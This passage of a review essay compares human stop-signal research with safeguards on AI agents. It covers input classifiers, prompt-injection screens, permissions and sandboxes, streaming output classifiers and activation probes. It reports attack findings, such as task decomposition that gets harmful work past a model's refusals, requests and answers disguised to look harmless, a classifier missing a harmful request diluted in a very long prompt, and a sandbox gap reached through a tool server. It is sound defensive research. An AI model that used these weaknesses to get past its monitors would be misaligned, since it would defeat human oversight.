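The race model treats going and stopping as independent, yet the neurons that carry them out inhibit one another. Researchers have studied this puzzle most closely in monkeys that cancel saccades, which are quick jumps of the eyes. *Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements* (Schall, 2013) describes two kinds of neuron. Gaze-holding neurons are active while the eyes stay still. After a target appears, activity in gaze-shifting neurons rises, and the eyes move when it reaches a threshold. When a monkey cancels a saccade, the gaze-holding neurons become active again and the gaze-shifting activity falls just before the SSRT has elapsed. The later the stop signal, the closer the gaze-shifting activity gets to the threshold before it falls.

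The network that Boucher and colleagues built to resolve the puzzle has one go unit and one stop unit. In simplified form, the activity G of the go unit changes over time as

dG/dt = g − bS + noise

Here g is the drive from the target, S is the activity of the stop unit, and b is how strongly the stop unit suppresses the go unit. The animal moves its eyes if G reaches a threshold.

The stop unit becomes active only after the stop signal has travelled through the visual system. Until then, S is zero and the equation is the same as on a trial without a stop signal, so any saccade that starts has its usual timing. Once the unit is active, a large b makes G collapse almost immediately. Suppose the SSRT is 100 ms and the two units interact only in the last 15 ms. A saccade due in the first 85 ms happens as it would have without the signal, and nearly every saccade due after 100 ms is prevented.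 The interaction can change the timing of only the few due in between, so the failed stops look as if the two units had raced independently.

A weak or gradual stop unit would detectably slow many saccades that it failed to prevent. According to Schall, the network matched both the monkeys' behaviour and their neural activity only when the stop unit acted late and strongly. Most of the SSRT therefore passes before the stop unit acts, and the suppression itself takes up very little of it.

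The source of such a strong effect is less clear. It may come from gaze-holding neurons, other parts of the basal ganglia, or local inhibition among the gaze-shifting neurons. *Cognitive Control and Automatic Interference in Mind and Brain* covers a later kind of model in which stopping cuts off the input to the go unit, so its activity stops growing. This resembles the cancel stage in rats, where the globus pallidus shuts off the drive at its source. The evidence for a late, strong interaction comes mainly from eye movements. In key-press experiments, failed stops are slow, which suggests that the interaction may begin earlier or be weaker for hand movements.

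### The point of no return

In a stop-signal task, an arrow tells people when to act. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) asked whether people can also cancel a movement they start at a time they choose. They used the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage over the motor areas that can begin more than a second before such a movement. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016), a review by a group that includes Schultze-Kraft, describes the experiment as a duel between a person and a computer.

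Ten participants sat with one foot near a button on the floor. They won a point for pressing it while a light was green and lost a point for pressing it after the light had turned red. In the first stage, the computer turned the light red at random moments, and participants won on about two trials in three. The researchers used brain recordings from this stage to train a program to recognize a coming movement. In the later stages, the program turned the light red whenever it predicted a movement, and participants won on only about one trial in three. On about 20 per cent of trials they pressed the button after the light had turned red. On about 15 per cent, electrodes on the calf showed that they started to move but stopped before pressing it.

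On the remaining trials the light turned red and the participant did not move. Either the participant had cancelled a movement early or the program had raised a false alarm. To find out which, the researchers had the program record its predictions on 40 per cent of trials without changing the light. Many of these predictions came more than 200 ms before a movement. When the light did turn red that early, hardly anyone moved, so people must have been cancelling. A second brain signal that accompanies preparation for movement provided further evidence. It was present on the ambiguous trials but not when the computer had turned the light red at random.

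People could therefore cancel a movement well after the readiness potential had begun. If the red light came less than about 200 ms before the movement was due, they could no longer avoid starting to move, but they could often still stop before pressing the button. The chance of cancelling successfully fell gradually around the 200 ms point.

The 200 ms figure probably reflects the stop process more than the movement. A person's SSRT is roughly that long, so a signal that comes 150 ms before a movement is too late even if the movement could still be halted. De Jong and colleagues found in 1990 that people can hold back a key press after the muscle has started to contract, and argued that hand movements have no point of no return. The two findings are compatible because inhibition can still act on a movement after it is too late for a new stop signal to help.

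Other methods place the boundary differently. *Probing for Intentions* reports an estimate by Matsuhashi and Hallett that people can no longer refrain from acting when a prompt comes about 130 ms before the movement. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* defines the boundary by the force of the hand on a sensor. Participants had begun to lift off the sensor on some successful stops, and a full movement followed only if the force dropped below a certain level.

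Blankertz and colleagues caution that the point of no return varies from trial to trial, and that it may be impossible to tell whether it has passed on a given trial. Their group had shown that a car could detect from a driver's brain and muscle signals that they were about to brake hard, and could start braking about 130 ms sooner. At 100 kilometres an hour, this shortens the stopping distance by more than three and a half metres. But the driver might have been about to change their mind and steer round the obstacle. They therefore advise against triggering critical actions from such predictions, because the person could have reconsidered in the time gained.

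### Libet's veto

The duel grew out of a long-running argument about free will. In the 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to move whenever they felt like it and to report when they decided to move. The readiness potential began several hundred milliseconds before the reported decision. Libet took this to mean that the brain starts an action unconsciously, and that the conscious mind can still veto it. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* gives the example of a person who suppresses an urge to hit someone. On Libet's view, people are responsible at least for the urges they fail to veto.

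This veto comes after the action is under way, so it is a form of late-stage inhibition and has little in common with an early veto on a request to an AI agent.

Libet's critics objected more to the nature of the veto than to the timing. Reimer, in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?*, describes Libet's veto as an immaterial power that intervenes in the brain from outside, an idea that many philosophers and scientists reject. Others use the term without assuming anything immaterial. *Predict or classify*, for example, includes a veto in its model of decisions but locates it in particular brain networks. The duel experiment supports the claim that people can cancel an action after the readiness potential has begun, but it provides little evidence about vetoes that people initiate themselves, because participants were stopping in response to a red light.

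Researchers have more recently questioned whether the readiness potential marks a decision at all. In early-decision accounts, the brain commits to a movement when the potential begins, perhaps a second ahead. In late-decision accounts, it commits just before the movement, and the earlier activity reflects only a changing inclination to act. One late-decision account treats this activity as random drift, with people tending to move when it happens to cross a threshold. Averaging the activity before many movements therefore produces a smooth rise, even if the brain made no decision during the rise.

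In one test of these accounts, 15 participants looked through nature photographs. On some trials they pressed a button to move on, and on others the picture changed by itself after a similar wait. The average brain recording showed a slow build-up that began between half a second and just over a second before a press, depending on how it was measured. Yet a machine-learning program that compared the two kinds of trial could barely tell that a press was coming until about 100 ms beforehand. When the researchers instead compared the moments before a press with an earlier part of the same recording, as many studies had done, presses seemed predictable about a second earlier. The same comparison found early "predictions" in simulated noise that contained nothing to predict.

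This is strong evidence that the early build-up is not a commitment, though scalp recordings could miss a commitment that shows only in individual neurons. If people have not yet decided when the readiness potential begins, then in most of the duel's early cancellations the participants were only leaning towards a movement when they saw the red light, and had no decision to overturn.

### Preparing to stop

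A person who expects to stop can prepare for it, which psychologists call proactive inhibition. Reactive inhibition is stopping in response to a signal. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* used two experiments, with 41 and 46 participants, to measure how much preparation helps. Stop signals came on half the trials in some blocks and a fifth in others, and participants knew which rate to expect.

When stop signals were frequent, participants responded 73 ms more slowly on ordinary trials in the first experiment and 91 ms more slowly in the second, although they had been told not to wait. Their stop-signal reaction times were only 11 and 12 ms shorter. The delay in responding was about seven times as large as the improvement in stopping speed, so preparation worked mainly by delaying the action. As a result, the stop signal could come 75 to 93 ms later and participants still stopped about half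 the time.

Participants also failed to respond on nearly 3 per cent of ordinary trials, compared with less than 1 per cent when stop signals were rare. But they pressed the wrong key less often (about 1.2 per cent of the time instead of 2), so some of the extra time went into choosing correctly.

### Stopping one action among several

People can stop all their movements faster than they can stop just one. In *Failed Stopping Transiently Suppresses the Electromyogram in Task-Irrelevant Muscles*, Mills, Fisher and colleagues (2025) had 18 participants hold down two buttons with their index fingers and lift both fingers when two rising bars reached a line. On some trials one or both bars stopped short, and the participant had to keep the matching finger down. The stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) averaged 287 ms for stopping both hands and 310 to 314 ms for stopping only one.

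Selective stopping also made the hand that was supposed to carry on move about 95 ms late. On ordinary trials, about nine in ten lifts came within 100 ms of the right moment, but only about half did when the other hand had to stop.

The participants also pressed their little fingers against the table throughout, so Mills and colleagues could look for effects on muscles not involved in the task. On trials where participants failed to stop, activity in these muscles dipped between 150 and 203 ms after the stop signal, compared with ordinary trials. The dip occurred in both hands, even when the signal concerned only one. Other experiments have found that stopping a hand movement makes leg muscles less excitable. A general pause would produce this dip, which shows that a stop can interfere with unrelated movements without preventing the intended one.

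The interference is smaller when the two movements are less tightly coupled. How selectively a person can stop therefore depends partly on how they prepared the movements, because movements prepared as a single unit are harder to separate afterwards.

### Early and late control

Stop-signal experiments have no real counterpart to an early veto. The participants have already agreed to the task, and even proactive inhibition happens within it. This research provides no evidence on whether refusing a request is better than accepting it and watching what follows.

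The research is more useful on how late a stop can begin. In the slideshow experiment, brain activity reliably predicted a movement only about 100 ms before it began, but in the duel a stop signal had to come about 200 ms before a movement to prevent it. The tasks and measurements differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the gap is real, an observer who waited for clear evidence of a coming movement would be too late to stop it, and one who signaled earlier would raise false alarms. Unlike a gate, an asynchronous monitor on an AI agent faces the same dilemma whenever the agent's actions take effect faster than the monitor can halt them.

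When time is short, a safety system could compromise by following the two-stage model. A quick, crude check could suspend everything an agent is doing at the first sign of trouble, and a slower check could then decide which actions to cancel. Unlike a pause in the brain, a software pause need not wear off, so the second check could take as long as it needed. But the pause would also delay harmless actions, much as stopping one hand delays the other. A developer would also have to decide in advance whether the suspended actions should go ahead or be cancelled if the second check never reached a decision.

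## The case for blocking at the input

An early veto rejects a request before the agent has made any tool calls, so nobody has to halt a command partway or restore a file. If the harness holds the request until the check finishes, even a slow check cannot reject it too late. Harm then gets through only when the check fails to reject a harmful request, which is the counterpart of a trigger failure.

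Supporters can also argue that an agent is more likely to refuse a task at the start than to abandon it later. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, gave 300 tasks to agents that operate a desktop computer and recorded when they refused. On the 250 tasks in this analysis, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus almost always refused at the first step if they refused at all. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model judges a task when it first sees it and rarely reconsiders once it starts carrying it out. The timing alone does not prove this, because a model that refuses the tasks it recognizes as harmful at the first step is left with the tasks whose danger it finds hardest to recognize.

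A second experiment gives a better reason to check at the start. The whole request may be visible only there. Some systems use one model to divide a task into parts and another to carry them out. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused when working alone but had attempted inside such a system. The model caused harm on 27.9 per cent of them when given the original requests again, and on 79.1 per cent when given the list of subtasks instead. For a similar reason, Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code checks each task that one agent hands to another. The receiving agent would otherwise treat the task as the user's own request.

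Developers can block at the input in three ways. A classifier can estimate whether a request is harmful. A screen can inspect files, web pages and other tool results before the model reads them. Permissions can deny the agent access to a resource, whatever it decides. Classifiers and screens fail when they misjudge the intent of the user or an attacker. Permissions don't depend on judging intent, so they still work when nobody has noticed the danger.

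### A classifier trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described an Anthropic design that became the starting point for later ones, including the company's Constitutional Classifiers++. The design aims to stop a chatbot from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It particularly targets universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field.

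The researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons, for example, forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes requests in each category, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers reword and translate these examples, add attacks that another model generated, and mix in ordinary harmless conversations. They then train two classifiers on this data. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new training data.

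The input classifier reads the whole request and decides whether to block it. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. It is trained to predict from each partial answer whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. The input classifier also blocks requests for harmful answers that the output classifier could miss because they make sense only to someone who has seen the request.

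Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product.

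Sharma and colleagues used a sample of queries from this contest to compare the parts of the system. Attacks succeeded about 14 per cent of the time against a model with ordinary safety training. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2 per cent, and then adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Since the researchers added it first, these figures do not show which classifier would do better alone.

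An improved version for chemical weapons blocked more than 95 per cent of a new set of automated attacks, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations, and the increase was more noticeable for harmless questions about chemistry. It also needed 23.7 per cent more computing.

According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), checks on outputs use more resources than checks on inputs, partly because they have more data to process. In Anthropic's sample, however, the input classifier had roughly 30 times as much text to process, because the average input was about 19,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the average answer was about 600.

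These results come from a chatbot that answered a fixed set of dangerous questions. The subject of a request for help with a chemical weapon is usually clear from its wording, but an instruction like "tidy up the cloud storage" gives almost no indication of what an agent will do.

### When the request looks harmless

The main objection to an early veto is that harm often does not show in the request. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,653 tasks in which each step looks routine but the steps together cause harm. The paper tests four guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognize unsafe text, on the task descriptions without showing them what the agent did.

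The guard models flagged between 0.9 and 4.1 per cent of the tasks when given only the first step. When given every step, the best flagged 27 per cent and the others 15 to 17 per cent. The first-step rates are low partly because the researchers chose first steps that look legitimate. The low rates for complete descriptions are more worrying, because the classifier then has the whole plan. Three guard models from the same family performed almost identically, although the largest had over ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Feng and colleagues therefore suspect that the training data is the problem. If so, a classifier trained on agent tasks might do much better.

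A better classifier would still face tasks whose harm develops later. In one of the agent systems that Feng and colleagues tested, a judge model found harmful behavior in 23 per cent of tasks after the first step and in 68 per cent after the third.

Ding and colleagues went further and made every request in their 300 tasks harmless. In one type of task, the user asks the agent to forward a document, which turns out to contain passwords. A classifier that judged the user's intent perfectly would approve all 300 requests. Yet Claude 4.5 Opus caused harm in at least one of three attempts on 48 per cent of the tasks, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 73 per cent. Most of the other agents exceeded 90 per cent.

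When Ding and colleagues rewrote the requests to be openly malicious, the rate of harm dropped substantially. An early veto therefore helps against people who state a harmful aim, but much less against accidents and hidden dangers.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

In a related objection, OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chatbot should not decide whether to help by guessing the user's intent. It reports that o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, fully answered one request for technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks but refused another that asked for the same details in different words. Many questions in biology and computer security are similarly "dual-use", because both a legitimate researcher and an attacker might ask them.

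Their alternative, safe completion, trains the model to give as much help as it safely can. For each answer, one score s measures how well it follows the safety policy and another score h measures how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

A detailed but dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe general explanation with s = 1 and h = 0.6 would get 0.6. A refusal can score well for helpfulness if it gives a reason and suggests a safe alternative. If the user states a clear intention to cause harm, the policy still calls for a refusal, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

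Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the one trained for safe completion gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and was about as safe on other prompts. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent.

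The differences between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe completion, were larger. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of its unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. But GPT-5 Thinking was also newer and more capable, so its training method may explain only part of the gap. The controlled comparison is better evidence, and its clearest result is that the model became more helpful without becoming less safe.

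Some later researchers have kept the refusal boundary. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, adjusts a model's internal activity as it answers to make its refusals more constructive.

The idea only partly carries over to agents. In the storage example, the agent could list the files it proposes to delete instead of refusing the task or deleting them. But an agent can't make a deletion safe by leaving out the dangerous details, as a chatbot can with an explanation, so something else has to check the action once the agent decides to act.

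### Screening what the agent reads

A screen looks for instructions that an attacker has planted in tool results. *RAISED* (2026), a study of how to make agents resist such attacks, describes a strict version in which a small classifier, Prompt Guard 2, scores each new tool result, and the system replaces any flagged result with a notice that it has omitted the data. Anthropic's auto mode instead passes the suspicious text on with a warning to treat it skeptically and return to the user's request. The warning does less harm when the screen flags a harmless result, because the agent still gets the data, but it relies on the agent to resist the attack.

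Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 of these classifiers on the text an agent would actually receive. Liu ran the correct tool calls for two simulated agent environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any AI model, so that every result was harmless, then planted attacks, ran the same calls again and labeled any result that changed as an attack. A third test, BIPIA, used emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

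The first column of the table shows how many harmless AgentDojo tasks each of the four classifiers would block at its normal setting. The other columns show how many attacks each caught when Liu set it to flag 1 per cent of harmless text.

| Classifier | Harmless tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
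| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard gave its highest danger score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. It did best on BIPIA because its developers had trained it on more than a thousand BIPIA examples. Its training data also included most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. It caught 52 per cent of those attacks when they appeared inside tool results, and 56 per cent of the attacks that were not in its training data. A classifier therefore seems to need training on the form of text it will screen, even if it has already been trained on the wording of the attacks. Horizon-Labs, whose developers trained it on documents and tool results with planted instructions, led both agent tests, although Liu found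 none of the tests' attacks in its training data.

Even good classifiers did poorly on some categories of attack. On BIPIA, attacks that asked for something unrelated to the user's task were the hardest to catch, and no classifier except PIGuard caught more than 39 per cent of them. All these figures are probably optimistic, because Liu chose the settings using the same harmless text as in the test, and the attackers did not adapt to the classifiers.

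A small case study, *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), reported worse results. Prompt Guard 2 flagged all three of the study's blunt control phrases but none of the study's 19 bundles of test material. A company cannot assume that a screen with a good published score will work on its own agent's data.

### Putting resources out of reach

Permissions work even when an agent's intent is hidden because they do not depend on predicting it. Suppose the storage agent's account can delete files only in the folder of old logs. Its command to delete exports-old then fails, whether the agent believed the stale note, followed an attacker's instructions or made a mistake. Similarly, unplugging the key in a stop-signal experiment would keep a press from registering, whatever the participant intended.

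Security engineers call the general rule least privilege. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it for agents as limiting their capabilities to the minimum the current task requires and adjusting that limit as the task changes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the agent should lose some or all of its permissions when the task ends. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies the rule to the list of tools shown to a model, on the grounds that every tool on the list is a power the agent holds. In practice, however, agents that people install on their own computers, such as OpenClaw, run with all the privileges of the user who starts them, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026).

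Restricting an agent's permissions can also make up for a weak screen. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. For example, an agent might lose the ability to send email after reading an unknown web page, so an attack on the page could not make it send one even if the screen missed the attack. An agent restricted this way can no longer do arbitrary tasks. The paper accepts this limit on the grounds that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to provide reliable guarantees.

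A restriction works only if the agent has no way around it. Developers often enforce permissions with a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a program can reach only approved files and network addresses. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes an agent, IronClaw, that runs its tools in a sandbox when it calls them directly, but not when it reaches them through a separate tool server. Another agent, NemoClaw, runs entirely inside a sandbox, which closes most such gaps.

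Whoever sets permissions doesn't have to predict intent, but does have to predict what the task will need. In the storage example, an administrator who had read the stale note might allow deletions in exports-old, while one who allowed no deletions would make the task impossible. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a sandbox for code that agents run, points out that a fixed policy has to be written before the agent decides what to run, even though the safe choice often depends on information that appears only during the task. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs its own configuration.

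The Singapore Consensus would let an agent gain more access during a task, but only with explicit authorization. This brings back the problem of judgment, because somebody has to decide on each request while the task is under way. The company might let the agent delete old logs freely and require approval for any other deletion. The approver would see the proposal to delete the exports-old folder and could look inside before answering.

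## The case for stopping during reasoning and generation

A model that has begun to reason or write its answer has turned the request into something more specific, but its text has no effect until the harness acts on it or somebody reads it. A decision to stop at this stage can therefore be based on better evidence than an early veto and still prevent the harm, except any that earlier tool calls have already caused.

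A model's activations can also become more informative about whether a conversation is harmful as the model writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) compared activations from harmful and harmless conversations. The two kinds overlapped immediately after the user's prompt. Further into the answer, they separated only when the researchers inserted a marker that normally opens the model's turn and read the activations there. The two kinds became harder to tell apart at the latest word of the answer.

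Most of this research concerns chatbots, where the harm is in the text. An agent's plan can be harmful without containing a suspicious word, so a check that works well on dangerous answers may do much worse on dangerous plans.

### Scoring an answer as it appears

A streaming classifier, like the output classifier in Anthropic's 2025 design, scores an answer while the model is still writing it, often token by token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes another, Stream Qwen3Guard, from the team behind the Qwen models.

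Training the classifier required marking where each harmful answer became harmful. Several models continued the answer from each point in the text. If at least 85 per cent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, harm was probably coming. Another model then judged only the text so far, without guessing what would follow. The label "unsafe" starts at the first token where both tests indicate harm. The second test matters because a harmless opening can often lead to a harmful ending, and a classifier trained only to predict the ending would stop the answer too early.

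To measure the delay, people marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers. The classifier's first flag fell within that sentence about 86 per cent of the time. It did worse on 569 samples that also included the model's written reasoning, which is less orderly than an answer, detecting the unsafe content within 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) about two thirds of the time.

*NExT-Guard* (2026), which presents a rival classifier, reports a less favorable result. Annotators marked the first unsafe word in 300 answers, and Stream Qwen3Guard tended to flag the answers before that word, perhaps in response to keywords. But *PGuard* (2026), which describes a third design, from Alibaba, reports a much larger problem with NExT-Guard. In two tests of excessive caution, NExT-Guard flagged 44 per cent of harmless answers, compared with 0.45 per cent for Stream Qwen3Guard. These are developers'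 tests of their competitors, and PGuard's developers had to choose NExT-Guard's settings themselves. Still, stopping harmful answers at the right point is of little use if the classifier also stops nearly half of the harmless ones.

Every streaming classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. A paragraph on how a fraud works might end with advice on avoiding it or with instructions for committing it. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two kinds of error to this missing context: false stops on sensitive but harmless answers, and missed stops on answers to disguised requests.

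### Judging the answer with its request

Anthropic's 2025 Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Attackers found ways to make the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. For example, an answer that says to heat a mixture for twenty minutes could be part of a recipe or of instructions for something much more dangerous, and a classifier needs the request to distinguish the two.

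Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore used an "exchange classifier", which reads the request first and then scores the answer in batches of tokens together with the request. This made the safeguards half as expensive again. To reduce the cost, the final system begins with a probe, which reuses activations that the model has already computed. At token t the probe's score is

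p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations from every layer of the model at that token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

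The probe runs on every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier, which Anthropic made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the larger classifier at 0.45. The two together did better than either alone, partly because their errors overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

The probe's threshold can be low because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal. In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal, so the second stage cleared more than 99 per cent of the escalated exchanges.

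| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

A serious weakness here means an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The final system clearly needs less computing, about one fortieth of what the exchange classifier uses. The gain in security is less certain because the last figure in the table rests on a single serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would have exposed about four, so chance could explain part of the difference. However, nobody found an attack that worked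 on all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying.

The new architecture accounts for less of the fall in refusals than it seems to. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent Anthropic reported in 2025. But when they rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

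### Smoothing over several tokens

A streaming classifier makes hundreds of decisions about one answer, and a single false flag is enough to end it. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless token in a thousand, and its errors are independent, a harmless answer of 600 tokens has about a 45 per cent chance of at least one false flag. Stopping the answer only after two flags in a row reduces that chance to about 0.06 per cent and adds one token of delay. Stream Qwen3Guard uses this rule. The benefit is smaller in practice, because a phrase that misleads a classifier at one token will often mislead it at the next.

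Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores more heavily. In training, they average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens. In deployment, they instead use a running average that weights recent tokens more, because it requires storing only one number.

A simplified example shows the trade-off in averaging token scores. Suppose that harmless tokens score −4 and harmful ones +4, and that the system stops the answer when the average rises above zero. With a window of 16 tokens, it stops at the ninth harmful token. With a window of four, it stops at the third. Now suppose that one odd word in a harmless answer scores +20. The average over 16 tokens is −2.5, so the answer continues. The average over four is +2, so the system stops the answer by mistake. A longer window therefore protects harmless answers but lets more harmful text through before the stop.

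The probe's training similarly accepts somewhat later stops in exchange for fewer false ones. Anthropic's labels describe whole exchanges, so a harmless opening counts as harmful if the answer later turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for such an opening towards 50 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. The probe then has to give a high score somewhere in a harmful exchange and nowhere in a harmless one, so it can give a low score to an opening that both share. It waits for the harm to appear, whereas the 2025 output classifier tried to predict it.

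When the researchers fixed the rate of false stops at 0.1 per cent, probes with smoothing missed fewer attacks than probes without it, so smoothing did more than trade one kind of error for another. The new weighting reduced misses further.

Developers can also save computation by scoring less often. PGuard updates its record of the answer at every token but can calculate a score at every tenth token instead of every one, which delays a flag by at most nine tokens. In an analysis with scores at every token, 86.3 per cent of the unsafe answers that PGuard detected triggered a flag within the first tenth of their length. The analysis leaves out the unsafe answers that PGuard missed and does not record where the harm began, so it does not show that PGuard detects harm quickly. Many of the answers may have been harmful from the first sentence.

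### Probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that averaging over too much text can hide an attack. Their probes check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmless long prompts in their tests had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code. A harmful request of a few lines barely changes the average over a prompt that long.

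| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over the prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over the prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest single scores | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The probe in the third row was trained to take weighted averages. A probe trained to use the highest single scores flagged fewer harmless prompts, but still flagged 7.8 per cent of them. The ten-token window worked much better because it is short enough for a brief request to stand out and long enough to dilute one odd word. Training the weighted-average probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but used 22 times the resources.

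On short prompts, the ten-token probe missed 8.6 per cent of attacks, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. The probe flagged fewer harmless security questions that resembled attacks, at 6.7 per cent against Gemini's 14.1 per cent, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Drawing on this work, Google has since deployed probes with Gemini.

Like Anthropic, Google combined a probe with a larger model, but Google's larger model decides only the uncertain cases, while Anthropic's also reviews the cases that look worst. Google's probe clears a prompt that scores below a lower threshold, flags one that scores above an upper threshold, and passes the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error are wide.

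In both designs, a harmful case that the probe clears never reaches the larger model. In stop-signal task terms, this is a trigger failure, and a better second stage cannot fix it. *PGuard* reports the same limit in its two-stage system, where the second stage improved results only by removing false flags. On a set of harmless conversations, the second stage reduced the share of blocked answers from 0.215 to 0.056 per cent.

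Kramár and colleagues tested only prompts, not answers in progress. Their results are good evidence on how to combine scores over many tokens, but they don't measure how soon a probe would stop an answer.

### Training a model to break off

Developers can stop a model from outside with a classifier or probe, or train it to stop itself. When Claude agents refused in the desktop experiments by Ding and colleagues, they almost always did so at the first step. In 2024, researchers had found a similar pattern within single answers.

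*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed that refusal training acted mainly on the opening words of a reply. Llama 2's chat model began its reply to 96 per cent of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but to 2.1 per cent when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Training could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its first few words.

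The probability of a harmful answer shows why this is fragile:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening)

If training ensures that a model never starts a harmful answer, it won't produce one, even if it would always finish one it had started. But if an answer somehow does start badly, nothing stops the model from continuing. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model went on to produce harmful content in 42 per cent of cases, rising to 57 per cent when they supplied 40 tokens.

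To fix this, they trained the model on "safety recovery examples", in which an answer begins with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switches abruptly to a refusal. After training with 256 of these, mixed with ordinary conversations, the rates fell to 2.8 and 4.5 per cent, and the model became only slightly less helpful.

In the same month, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed to disrupt the harmful answer instead of teaching a refusal. Their training compares the new model's activations, r_new, with the original model's, r_old, and minimizes two quantities:

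- on harmful text: max(0, cos(r_old, r_new))
- on harmless text: the distance between r_old and r_new

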